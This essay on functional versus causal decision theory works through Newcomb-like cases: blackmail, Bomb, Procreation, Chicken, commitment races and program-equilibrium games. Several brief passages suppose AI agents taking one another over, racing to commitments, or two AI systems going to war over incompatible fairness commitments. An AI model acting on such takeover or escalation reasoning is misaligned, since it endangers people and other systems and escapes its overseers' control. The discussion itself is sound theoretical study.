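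Suppose she has a year to make her 36 visits and feels tired tonight. She might assume that her function outputs "skip" whenever she is tired. If she is tired in 10 weeks of the year, she still makes 42 visits and gains $10,000 by skipping the others. If she is tired in 20 weeks, she makes only 32 visits, gaining $20,000 but losing $1,000,000. If she instead describes tonight as a night when she doesn't feel like going, that description may fit all 52 weeks. FDT doesn't specify which description she should use.

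An agent who chooses policies can avoid this problem without judging how similar two weeks are. She picks a rule for the whole year, such as going for the first 36 weeks and skipping the last 16. Next week she compares the same rules using the same prior and goals, so she picks the same one and follows it.

But this works only if her goals stay the same, and if they do, a CDT agent with a deadline will get fit too. Someone who joins a gym in January may care much less about fitness by March. Her decision in March then comes from a function with different goals, and it is unclear whether that decision depends on what her function outputs in January. Schwarz's question about which other outputs to hold fixed therefore comes up even within one person's life.

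### Reasoning without one's source code

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai asks how people are supposed to reason about such links between their decisions and other agents'. Updateless decision theory assumes that an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. Whether its decision is linked to another agent's is then a well-defined mathematical problem, even if a hard one. People can't read their own source code, and as Kocurek noted, most can't identify their algorithm by introspection.

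One commenter suggests that people may have something like unconscious access to their source code, since they seem to sense intuitively what kind of mind would count as them. The commenter also proposes a formal theory that lets agents be uncertain about their own code. Dai replies that he would still call most of the problems on his list "wide open". An intuitive sense of who is like her might help someone facing a twin, but it won't help a voter work out whether 100 strangers share her decision function or 10,000.

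Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people can often notice when someone is predicting them and consider how their actions affect the prediction. This is more useful when dealing with a friend or a business partner than in an election, where the other voters aren't trying to predict any one voter.

To apply FDT to voting, a person would first need to know what her decision depends on. She may think she votes out of duty when she actually votes only in good weather. She would then need to know how many other people decide in the same way, which candidates they support, and how likely that many votes are to change the result.

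She could get some evidence from a survey, but people who give the same reasons for voting may not be acting on them. As with Ann and Beth, she would learn more by seeing whether their behaviour changes under the same conditions as hers, such as when the polling place moves further away. Even then, they might only share a dislike of travelling.

If she remains unsure, she can average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks the linked group is equally likely to contain 100 or 10,000 supporters of her candidate. With the earlier figures, voting is worth 20 cents in the first case and $20 in the second. The average is $10.10, so she should vote if voting costs her $5. But if she gives the larger group a probability of only 20%, the average is $4.16 and she should stay at home. She has little evidence for choosing between these probabilities.

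### Caring about others instead

Schwarz argues that one can design agents who follow CDT but cooperate and refuse blackmail because they have different preferences.

His example is Twinky, who has been arrested along with her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But suppose Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, Twinky reduces their total sentence from ten years to two by staying silent too. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever Twinky does, so she loses nothing by staying silent.

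Much less concern for the other person is enough to justify cooperating in the twin dilemma with Ann and Beth. Whatever Beth does, Ann gives up $1,000 by cooperating and increases Beth's winnings by $1,000,000. If Ann values each of Beth's dollars at w of her own, CDT recommends cooperating when w is above 0.001. This is also the threshold for s, so her cooperation wouldn't show whether she cares a little about Beth or thinks there is a small chance that they share a function.

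Pride can play the same role in blackmail. Schwarz describes Donald, who can pay Stormy to keep quiet about an indiscretion or expose her as a blackmailer, which would ruin them both. If Donald would rather ruin them both than pay, CDT recommends refusing. If Stormy knows this, she has no reason to blackmail him.

Schwarz thinks evolution may have favoured preferences like these. If he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about others. He allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's advice correct.

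Schwarz's proposal doesn't show that CDT can lead selfish twins to cooperate, because his agents have different payoffs and so face a different problem. In the original dilemma, dollars stand for utility, so the payoffs already include any concern the twins have for each other. His proposal is better understood as an explanation of why people cooperate and as an alternative way to design agents who do.

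Concern for others can also explain voting. Suppose a CDT agent values strangers' money as much as her own and thinks her candidate would make 20 million people $100 better off. Her one chance in 10 million of deciding the election is then worth $200 to her. Science News reports that economists explain voting similarly, as an act of altruism.

The ten-voter example separates the two explanations more clearly. Suppose each of the ten would receive $1,000,000 if all of them voted. A CDT agent who values the others' gains as much as her own should vote if she thinks each of the others has a probability above about 0.36 of voting, compared with 0.46 if she values only her own gain. But if she is sure the others will stay at home, her vote can't help anyone, however much she cares about them. An FDT agent may still vote if she thinks the others share her decision function.

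The two explanations also differ when a blackmailer sends the same demand to everyone, without predicting who will pay. Refusing doesn't make an FDT agent less likely to receive this demand, so she should pay $1 to avoid ruin, while a sufficiently proud agent still refuses.

In Newcomb's problem, there is no one else to care about, and Schwarz accepts that his CDT agent would take both boxes. He says situations like this practically never arise in worlds like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomblike problems are common, but their everyday examples involve other people or one's future self, so concern for others or pride in keeping a resolution could also affect the decision.

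An experimenter could try to separate concern for others from FDT reasoning by having people play a prisoner's dilemma, sometimes against a partner who reasons like them and sometimes against one who chooses by tossing a coin. If the subjects care equally about both partners, concern gives them the same reason to cooperate with each, whereas FDT gives them a reason to cooperate only with the first. But people may care more about those who resemble them. To check this, the experimenter could also ask how much subjects would pay to give each partner money when the partner has no choice to make.

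## Should an agent follow the theory when doing so means a certain loss?

In Schwarz's example, Donald refuses to pay Stormy's blackmail because he would rather ruin them both than give in. An FDT agent may refuse even if she has no pride and knows that refusing will ruin her. Her reason is that blackmailers are less likely to threaten people who refuse, but this doesn't help her once she has been threatened.

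### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of this themselves, adapted from Soares and Fallenstein, and count it as a success for FDT. An agent receives a letter from a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate them both. A program he wrote sent the letter and will publish the information unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Nothing else can stop the program, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. He doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he would have started the program only if he had predicted that she would pay when she got the letter.

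CDT and EDT agents pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he threatens them. If they had the chance beforehand, they would pay up to $1,000 to bind themselves to refuse.

The FDT agent's graph has the same structure as the one for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The node for her response to the letter has an arrow to the blackmailer's prediction, which determines whether the letter comes. If she sets that node to "pay", he starts the program and she loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", he doesn't start it and she loses nothing, so she refuses.

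With a perfect predictor, an FDT agent never gets the letter. Suppose instead that the blackmailer has a probability e of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Then:

Paying: −$1,000

Refusing: e × (−$1,000,000)

Refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. They also say the agent would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which makes the average cost $1,100.

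At an error rate of 0.09%, 900 out of every million refusers get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each. Each of them knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that paying $1,000 would prevent the loss. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she should refuse anyway, because refusers lose less on average than payers. She also wouldn't want to switch to CDT for the day, because she reasons that if FDT's followers made such switches, blackmailers would threaten them more often.

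Schwarz points out that, with a perfect predictor, the agent evaluates refusing by considering only a scenario in which no letter comes, and so one in which she never refuses anything. That scenario can't show what would happen if she refused, since it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse. He recommends that FDT's defenders stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and talk only about what would happen if FDT had a different output. Equation (4) already does this, so the change wouldn't affect the theory's advice. But it would make the advice harder to defend by appeal to common sense, because people would ordinarily say that if she refused now, she would lose $1,000,000.

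Critics may also say that FDT agents are deluded about what they control. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT agents are in the same position. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can perform only one of the acts he considers, but he still has to imagine performing the others. With a perfect predictor, he also has to imagine that she has made a mistake.

This comparison is fair if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, because then nobody could receive the letter and refuse. It is less convincing if the blackmailer can make mistakes. A CDT agent holding the letter compares two futures that are both consistent with his having received it, whereas an FDT agent considering refusal gives most of the weight to a past in which the letter was never sent, even though she can see that it was.

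FDT's advice depends on how an agent who refuses to pay might come to receive the letter. Suppose the blackmailer predicts perfectly, but there is one chance in 500 that a bug starts the program. If the letter looks the same either way, refusing costs the agent $2,000 on average, so she pays. If the letter reveals that a bug started the program, it is a different observation with its own node. The blackmailer's prediction doesn't depend on that node, so the agent pays then too. She would also pay if her prior P were the one she held after the letter arrived.

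### Paying $1 to avoid ruin

Schwarz makes refusing look worse by shrinking the payment to $1. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people will react, but not infallible. She is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. FDT tells her to refuse because she probably wouldn't have faced the threat if she were someone who refuses. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, and asks how FDT's reason could be relevant when avoiding the threat "isn't on the table".

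Schwarz doesn't say how reliable the blackmailer is, and FDT's advice depends on it. If ruin costs the victim $1,000,000, FDT prescribes refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If he threatens one refuser in 10,000, refusing costs her $100 on average, so FDT prescribes paying. The threshold is the payment divided by the damage, so the smaller the payment, the more reliable the blackmailer must be for FDT to prescribe refusing. The reliability required makes Schwarz's case less likely to arise, but refusing seems no more sensible when it does.

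A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that the case is impossible. If the blackmailer always knows what people will do, he never threatens an FDT agent, so anyone who receives the threat can be certain that she won't follow FDT. If he sometimes makes mistakes, the situations in which FDT does worse than CDT are less likely than those in which it does better. Schwarz answers that he always meant the blackmailer to be fallible, so the case is possible. He accepts that FDT does better on average, but denies that this makes its advice correct.

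The LessWrong user dxu offers a different defence, which another commenter quotes to Schwarz. dxu argues that someone reading the letter could be a hypothetical version of the agent, whose reaction the blackmailer is considering, and that she very probably is one if she refuses. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Like the idea in *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, dxu's suggestion can be literally true only if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation. Otherwise, it amounts to saying that the victim should choose as if the threat hadn't yet arrived, which Schwarz denies.

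Schwarz finds refusing to pay insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational. He admits that his reaction isn't much of an argument, and he thinks neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which following FDT means certain death. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but she can see a live bomb in it, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted Right, and nothing if he predicted Left. He errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note saying he predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

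CDT and EDT both prescribe paying the $100. In the FDT agent's graph, an arrow runs from the node for what she does on seeing the bomb to the prediction, and from there to the contents of Left. Let L be the amount of money that would be as bad for her to lose as her life. When she sets the output, she gets:

Taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × (−L)

Taking Right: about −$100

Under FDT, she should therefore take the bomb unless L is above about $10²⁶, around a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

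FDT gives the same result at error rates much higher than MacAskill's one in a trillion trillion. If the agent counts death as a loss of $10 million, FDT prescribes taking Left whenever the predictor is wrong less than once in 100,000 cases. At half that error rate, if a million such agents faced the problem, about five would burn to death and the others would save $100 each. MacAskill's rate makes the advice look safer because the deaths almost never happen.

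MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each action would get her should choose the action with the highest utility. The agent in Bomb knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100, so by this principle she should take Right. One might object that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of anything she observes. MacAskill replies that this depends on what counts as evidence, and that a similar principle would cover agents who are almost certain.

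The principle is very plausible, but it rules out refusing blackmail with the letter in hand and taking one transparent box when both are full. Anyone who has accepted FDT's advice in those cases has already rejected the principle. Bomb may still change some of their minds, because the intuition against leaving $1,000 behind is easier to give up than the intuition against burning to death.

Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The bet was still a good one. In the story, agents who take Left on seeing a bomb almost never see one. If 10 billion such agents each faced the problem once a second, one of them would see a bomb about once every three million years on average.

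The gambler differs from the agent in an important way, however, because he has already placed his bet, while she can still take Right and live. A gambler who could withdraw his stake after a losing roll would do so. Demski could reply that no casino would accept a bet on those terms, and that the predictor would likewise have foreseen the agent taking Right. The disagreement is over whether the agent's choice is part of the bet or comes after she has lost it, and the comparison can't settle this.

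Demski also proposes that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to describe a procedure that predictably puts agents into it, and that we should judge a decision theory by how its followers do under that procedure. For Bomb, the procedure is to predict each agent's choice and then prepare the boxes. Nearly all agents who would take Left find it empty. If the procedure were instead to put a bomb in everyone's Left box and leave everyone the same note, FDT would prescribe Right. The rule clarifies which probabilities FDT should use. But MacAskill's question is about an agent who has already reached the last step of the procedure, and the rule assumes that she should still care about the earlier steps.

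Taking Left is also hard to reconcile with what the agent should expect of herself. Suppose that, before looking into the box, she thought there was one chance in a trillion that she would take Right on seeing a bomb. The bomb is about 10²⁴ times as likely if she is going to take Right, so once she sees it, the odds are about a trillion to one that she will take Right. This explains why it is hard to picture an FDT agent taking Left after seeing the bomb, but it doesn't settle which box she ought to take.

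### What the simulation saw, and whether to believe the note

Bomb has continued to attract replies. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) is meant to refute MacAskill's article and discusses Bomb first. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) starts from the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure.

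Even if we know that the predictor in Bomb relied on the agent's decision procedure, FDT's advice still depends on which of the procedure's outputs the predictor examined. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* asks whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left or an empty box.

If the agent saw that Left was empty, she would take it, since it would be free and harmless. So if she finds a bomb there, the predictor must have made one of his rare mistakes. The arrow to his prediction starts from the node for what she does on seeing an empty box, so what she does on seeing a bomb has no effect on whether he puts one there. FDT therefore agrees with MacAskill that she should take Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb.

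They disagree only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. In that case, the commenter notes, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about what happens to herself, she might take Right, reasoning that Left would kill her if she is real, while neither choice can hurt her if she is the simulation, which will end as soon as she chooses. Updateless decision theory does not accommodate this attitude, which is an example of what Dai calls indexical values. Another commenter argues that even someone this selfish would have wanted to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter replies that she made no such commitment, so it is rational for her to take Right.

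Suppose instead that she cares only about the real agent, as in *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*. CDT then has two stable answers. If she expects to take Left whenever she sees a bomb, she is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent would almost never see one. Taking Right would then place a bomb in front of a real agent who is going to take Left, so she takes Left. But if she expects to take Right, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Taking Left would save the real agent $100 if she is the simulation and kill her if she is the real agent, so she takes Right. The first answer is cheaper, but under CDT an agent who expects to take Right has no reason to switch.

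Another commenter thinks that someone in this situation is more likely to have false information about the predictor, and that she should take Right. Even a small chance of this can change FDT's advice. Suppose that, before looking, the agent assigns probability u to Left containing a bomb whatever her function outputs, perhaps because the predictor was a fraud who always put one there. Taking Left then has an expected loss of about u × L. If L is $10 million, she should take Right unless u is below one in 100,000. Almost anyone who found such a note would have more doubt than that, so FDT would advise nearly all real people to pay the $100. MacAskill rules out these doubts, which is legitimate in a thought experiment, but readers may find them hard to set aside, and their reaction to the case may partly reflect them.

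*Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment* (2026) keeps FDT's recommendations but justifies following them as a way of "cooperating with your past self", which it regards as a consideration from outside decision theory. On this view, taking Left needn't be good for the agent now, which is easier to believe than the claim that she benefits from taking the bomb. But its defenders have to explain why she should give up her life for the sake of an earlier self who, in MacAskill's story, never made a plan for this situation and has nothing left to gain from it.

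### Procreation

The blackmailer and the predictor both examine the agent before they act. Schwarz describes a third case, in which nobody examines the agent. A woman is deciding whether to have a child, and she knows that having one would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised people in this position not to have children, she might not exist, and she places a high value on existing, even miserably. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells her to have the child.

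In her graph, arrows run from one function node to her own choice and to her father's, and from his choice to her existence. Let r be the probability that he ran the same function on the same problem. Assume that a father who didn't would have had her anyway. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, having a child would reduce that by 40, and never existing is worth 0. When she sets the output, she gets:

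Having a child: 100 − 40 = 60

Not having one: (1 − r) × 100

She should have the child if r is above 0.4. More generally, FDT prescribes having the child whenever r times the value of existing is greater than the misery. If a father who didn't share her function had only a 50% chance of having her, the threshold would fall to 0.25.

Under CDT, she should not have a child, because nothing she does now can affect whether she was born. Her life is then worth 100 instead of 60. Schwarz therefore presents this as a case where FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents.

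She can say that r is high only if she believes that her father's input matched hers, and there are three reasons to doubt that it did. First, he may have expected to enjoy being a parent, in which case FDT would have prescribed having a child regardless of what it prescribes for people who expect to be miserable. Second, he may have had no reason to think that his own father followed FDT. His existence would then have given him no reason to have a child, and FDT would have prescribed not having one. Third, he valued his existence and she values hers, and these are the same goal only if we describe both as "valuing one's own existence". The input problem leaves open whether to describe goals in this way.

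The commenter who thought the blackmail case impossible says this one is impossible too. If the father faced the same choice for the same reasons, so did the grandfather, and so on back. There must have been a first ancestor whose father didn't follow FDT. Having a child would only have made that ancestor miserable, so he wouldn't have had one, and none of his descendants would exist.

This argument works only if everyone in the family knows whether their father followed FDT. Suppose the grandfather, the father and the daughter all follow FDT, while the great-grandfather didn't and had a child anyway. None of the three knows which generation they belong to, so each assigns a probability of two thirds to having a father who followed FDT. That is above 0.4, so all three have children and the story is consistent. The grandfather is the only one whose birth didn't depend on FDT's advice, and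 he would have been better off without a child, but he can't tell that he is the grandfather.

Schwarz replies to the commenter that he only meant the father probably made the same choice for the same reasons, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents then do better. One could say that the family contains three people with lives worth 60 if FDT advises having children, and one person with a life worth 100 otherwise. This favours FDT only if the missing lives count as losses. Among the people who actually exist, the average falls from 100 to 60.

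The agent counts not existing as a loss, but for that loss to affect her decision, she needs a prior that leaves open whether she exists. If P already includes her existence, she exists whichever option she chooses, so she should avoid the misery. In the blackmail case, she could at least remember a time before the letter came. But nobody has ever been uncertain of her own existence in the way this calculation requires, so the prior has to describe a point of view she never had.

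FDT's defenders can reply to the other two cases in a way that doesn't work for Procreation. Suppose an engineer could choose the agent's program before anyone predicted her behaviour. He would make her refuse to pay a sufficiently reliable blackmailer, and he would make her take Left if the simulation was going to see a bomb. But an engineer building only the daughter would make her childless, since her father never examined her program and had his child long before she ran it. As Schwarz notes, FDT tells her to suppose that the theory in general has a certain output, not merely that she is disposed to act in a certain way.

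A defender could adopt the criterion from *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, under which a choice depends on the agent only if changing her program would change that choice. This would remove the arrow from her function to her father's choice, and FDT would prescribe not having the child. But it would also remove the arrow from Ann's function to Beth's choice, and the twins would defect. For FDT to prescribe cooperating with a twin but not repeating the father's choice, the two cases must differ in some relevant way. The obvious difference is that the agent already knows what her father did, whereas Ann doesn't know what Beth will do. But under equation (4), the agent doesn't update on what she knows, so this difference alone can't change what FDT prescribes.

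## What should agents do when each reasons about the others?

In the twin dilemma, Ann can pick the best joint result because she and Beth run the same function on the same problem. Agents with different payoffs, beliefs or algorithms can't choose by comparing joint outputs, and each may have to predict another agent who is trying to predict her.

### How far symmetry goes

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of joint reasoning superrationality. As Fourny explains in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Hofstadter's procedure applies to symmetric games, which look the same to every player. Ideal reasoners in the same situation will reach the same answer, so they need to compare only the outcomes where everyone acts alike and choose the best one. Identical FDT agents would also choose this way.

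In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare (go straight) or swerve. If both dare, they crash and lose $9 each. If only one dares, she gets $5 and the other driver gets $1. If both swerve, they get $3 each. Without randomizing, identical FDT agents choose the same action, so they swerve to avoid a crash. Rolling private dice doesn't improve their expected payoff. If the function outputs "dare with probability p" and each driver rolls her own dice, each expects 3 − 12p² dollars, which is highest when p is 0.

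Symmetry no longer helps in the Scheduling Game from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024). Without communicating, Ann and Beth must each pick one of three slots for a meeting, and they get nothing if they pick different slots. Slot 1 is worth $3 to Ann and $1 to Beth, slot 2 is worth $1 to Ann and $3 to Beth, and slot 3 is worth $1 to each. Even if they run the same algorithm, it receives Ann's goals in one case and Beth's in the other, so if it always picks the agent's favourite slot, Ann picks slot 1, Beth picks slot 2, and both get nothing.

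An agent who chose a policy before learning whether she was Ann or Beth would do better. Sending both to slot 1 or both to slot 2 is worth $2 to her on average, and she could break the tie by a fixed rule. But this requires a prior from a time when she didn't know her own goals. A commenter on Dai's 2023 list of open problems imagines an agent who has just woken up and whose utility function is in a sealed envelope. Before opening it, she could commit to cooperating with everyone who ever faces the same choice, and so would never kill a sleeping agent to steal five dollars. Dai doubts that such agents would care about one another, and expects one to take over another if it could do so without bad consequences for itself. Equation (4) fits Dai's view better, because V is the agent's own utility and she has it from the start.

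Fourny extends superrationality to asymmetric games in another way. He assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world, and he repeatedly deletes outcomes that give a player less than she could guarantee herself. In the twin dilemma, each player can guarantee $1,000 by defecting, so this rule deletes the outcomes where someone gets nothing. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees $1,000,000, so the rule deletes mutual defection too. Fourny proves that at most one outcome can survive, and that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

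Ruling out every outcome that gives an agent less than it can guarantee itself sometimes leaves no outcomes. In Chicken, each driver can guarantee $1 by swerving, which rules out the crash. Each driver can then guarantee $5 by daring, so each rejects any outcome that pays them less. But no outcome pays both drivers $5.

### Two FDT agents and one causal agent

Dai's list also includes a puzzle about a mixed population. Suppose a group contains two FDT agents and one CDT agent. They all know this, but nobody can tell who the others are. Two of them, picked at random, play the twin dilemma once. An FDT agent who plays has an even chance of meeting the other FDT agent, who will do whatever she does:

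Cooperating: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

Defecting: 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $1,000

She cooperates. The CDT agent always meets an FDT agent, so he defects and gets $1,001,000.

Most of this gap arises because the CDT agent always faces a cooperator, while each FDT agent faces one only half the time. In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet an FDT agent, the CDT agents would be only $1,000 ahead. Dai finds even this lead puzzling, because one of the main arguments for theories like FDT is that CDT agents would want to become more like FDT agents. This CDT agent would not want to, because if he switched, all three would cooperate and he would get $1,000,000, $1,000 less than he gets now.

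One response is that the CDT agent is in a good position. You benefit when others think their choices are linked to yours and you know they aren't, just as you benefit from knowing that you can cheat without getting caught. On this view, the case is no more of a problem for FDT than the fact that people sometimes gain by cheating.

Another commenter thinks the advantage comes from belonging to a smaller group. If each of two groups cares only about its own members, the larger group has more to gain from cooperating, and the smaller one can defect against it. Dai replies that the smaller group has no such advantage when the numbers are reversed. A lone FDT agent who knows the other two are CDT agents will defect, as they do, and everyone gets $1,000.

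A third commenter imagines a population of only FDT agents, with 99% in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. Those in red rooms might defect because they rarely meet each other, while those in blue rooms still have reason to cooperate. An FDT agent in a red room would then have any advantage that the CDT agent has. With the twin-dilemma payoffs, though, fewer than one in 1,000 partners would have to be in red rooms, rather than 1%, because a red-room agent gains $1,000 by defecting but loses $1,000,000 whenever her partner is also in a red room. The commenter also notes that the agents must already know their colours in the prior. An agent who chose a policy before learning her colour would cooperate in both rooms.

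Another objection is that the FDT agents cooperate only because they can't secretly change their code. Dai answers that an FDT agent who considered switching to CDT would expect the other FDT agent to switch too, so she would not switch.

These replies explain the result but don't restore the claim that every CDT agent has a reason to switch. The FDT agents aren't making a mistake by their own standards, since they would get only $1,000 each by defecting. They would choose differently if V included a concern about finishing behind the CDT agent, for example because he could use his winnings to take over later.

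### A rock that never swerves

In the same discussion, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that no decision theory could do best against every opponent. Suppose an ideal theory X led to a single outcome in every game. In Chicken, an X agent would swerve against a rock with "straight" written on it, since swerving earns $1 and going straight loses $9. Two X agents would have to get a symmetric outcome, such as both swerving for $3 each. So the rock gets $5 against an X agent, while another X agent gets only $3.

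Changing X doesn't help. If X dared against the rock, it would lose $9, and two copies of X can't both get $5 from each other. If the drivers can see the same coin, X could use a toss of it to decide who swerves, but that is also worth $3 on average in this game.

Dai objects that a rock isn't a decision theory, so it doesn't raise the same puzzle as a CDT agent who prefers to keep following CDT. The rock's success also depends on rocks being rare. If a fraction k of drivers are rocks and the rest follow X, a rock's expected payoff is 5 − 14k dollars and an X agent's is 3 − 2k, so rocks do better only when k is below one sixth. Still, an X agent who knows she is about to meet another X agent would like to have been a rock.

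### Racing to commit

In a game of Chicken, a driver can make herself unable to swerve by throwing out her steering wheel where the other driver can see. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice produced their present options. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out her wheel wins, because the other will then swerve. Kokotajlo says such agents want to commit as soon as possible, and the results can be disastrous.

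"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they act. If Ann works out what Beth will do before settling her own policy, she will adapt to it. If Beth has settled hers without thinking about Ann, Ann swerves. Each therefore gains by settling her policy before thinking about the other, though both would be safer if they thought longer.

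FDT can make an agent harder to push around. Suppose Beth plans to throw out her wheel if she predicts that Ann would respond by swerving. If Ann's function outputs "swerve" when the wheel is gone, Beth throws it out and Ann gets $1. If it outputs "dare", Beth keeps her wheel and swerves, except that with probability e she throws it out anyway. Ann then expects:

(1 − e) × $5 − e × $9 = $5 − e × $14

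This is better than $1 if e is below 2/7 (about 29%). In that case, Ann has the same reason to dare as an FDT agent has to refuse blackmail.

But if Beth is also an FDT agent, she can make the same calculation about Ann. Each might adopt a policy of daring whatever the other does, expecting the other to foresee this and swerve, and they would crash. Identical agents who knew they were identical would avoid this by considering what happens when both follow the same policy. For other agents, the right value of e depends on how Beth's function responds to Ann's, which depends on how Ann's responds to Beth's. The graph in Equation (4) must already include these responses, but the equation doesn't provide a way to find them.

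Becoming updateless makes the race more dangerous because it amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo writes that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he couldn't commit to anything.

Agents may also commit to different ideas of fairness. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

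The two solutions can conflict. Suppose Ann and Beth can share up to $100, but Beth has no use for more than $50. If they can't agree, they get nothing. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes their gains proportional to the most each could have got, which is $100 for Ann and $50 for Beth, so Ann gets $66.67 and Beth $33.33. If Ann has committed to the second solution and Beth to the first, their demands add up to $116.67, and neither gets anything.

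Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and make better commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), posted in April 2025, originally argued that an agent could escape by not simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the proposal can keep a slight overlap in demands from leading to disaster when both agents race.

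### Programs that read each other's source code

Agents who could inspect each other might avoid some of these problems. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code and returns an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only her own.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. No opponent can exploit it, but as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, two CliqueBots with different encodings will defect against each other. FairBot instead cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots find these proofs and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

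FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which costs it $1,000 in the twin dilemma for no benefit. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

Reading code would also change the result in Dai's mixed population. If it let the FDT agents recognize each other, they would defect only against the CDT agent. Each FDT agent would then expect 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500, while the CDT agent would get $1,000 and so have a reason to become more like them.

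Real agents rarely have such complete access to each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately instead of requiring formal proofs. Duclaux and colleagues give each program only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency let equilibria sustain more cooperation. It also increased cooperation in a model where more successful programs became more common.

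However, transparency permits many equilibria, and some of them are bad for everyone. Results known as folk theorems show that any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what she can guarantee herself can be an equilibrium for some pair of programs. Suppose each program in the twin dilemma cooperates 1% of the time if the other follows the same rule, and otherwise always defects. If they randomise independently, each player expects $10,990. A player who switches to another program gets at most $1,000, so neither switches, even though both would get $1,000,000 if they always cooperated.

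DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can also fail to reach any equilibrium. In the Scheduling Game, Ann might submit "always slot 1" because she expects Beth's program to pick slot 1 if it reads exactly that code and slot 2 otherwise. Beth might submit "always slot 2" for the corresponding reason. Each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, but the programs pick different slots, so both players get nothing. Reading the other program doesn't help, because both programs ignore what they read.

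### Cooperating with similar agents

A much cruder signal than source code can also support cooperation. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a policy whose only input is a number measuring how different the two policies are. One example is the milder prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which defecting gains a player $1,000 and the other player's cooperation is worth $3,000 to her. Each policy cooperates if its input is no higher than its threshold. The input is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

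If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose Ann lowers hers to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so she cooperates only when the noise is below 0.8 and defects 20% of the time. This saves her $200 on average, but Beth now defects 10% of the time, which costs Ann $300 on average. Ann therefore does better by keeping her threshold at 1.

This gives Ann a reason to cooperate without supposing that her function has a different output. Her choice of policy changes the number that Beth's policy receives, so a CDT agent choosing a policy would also cooperate. But the players need a trustworthy measure of similarity, which FDT agents in separate rooms might not have.

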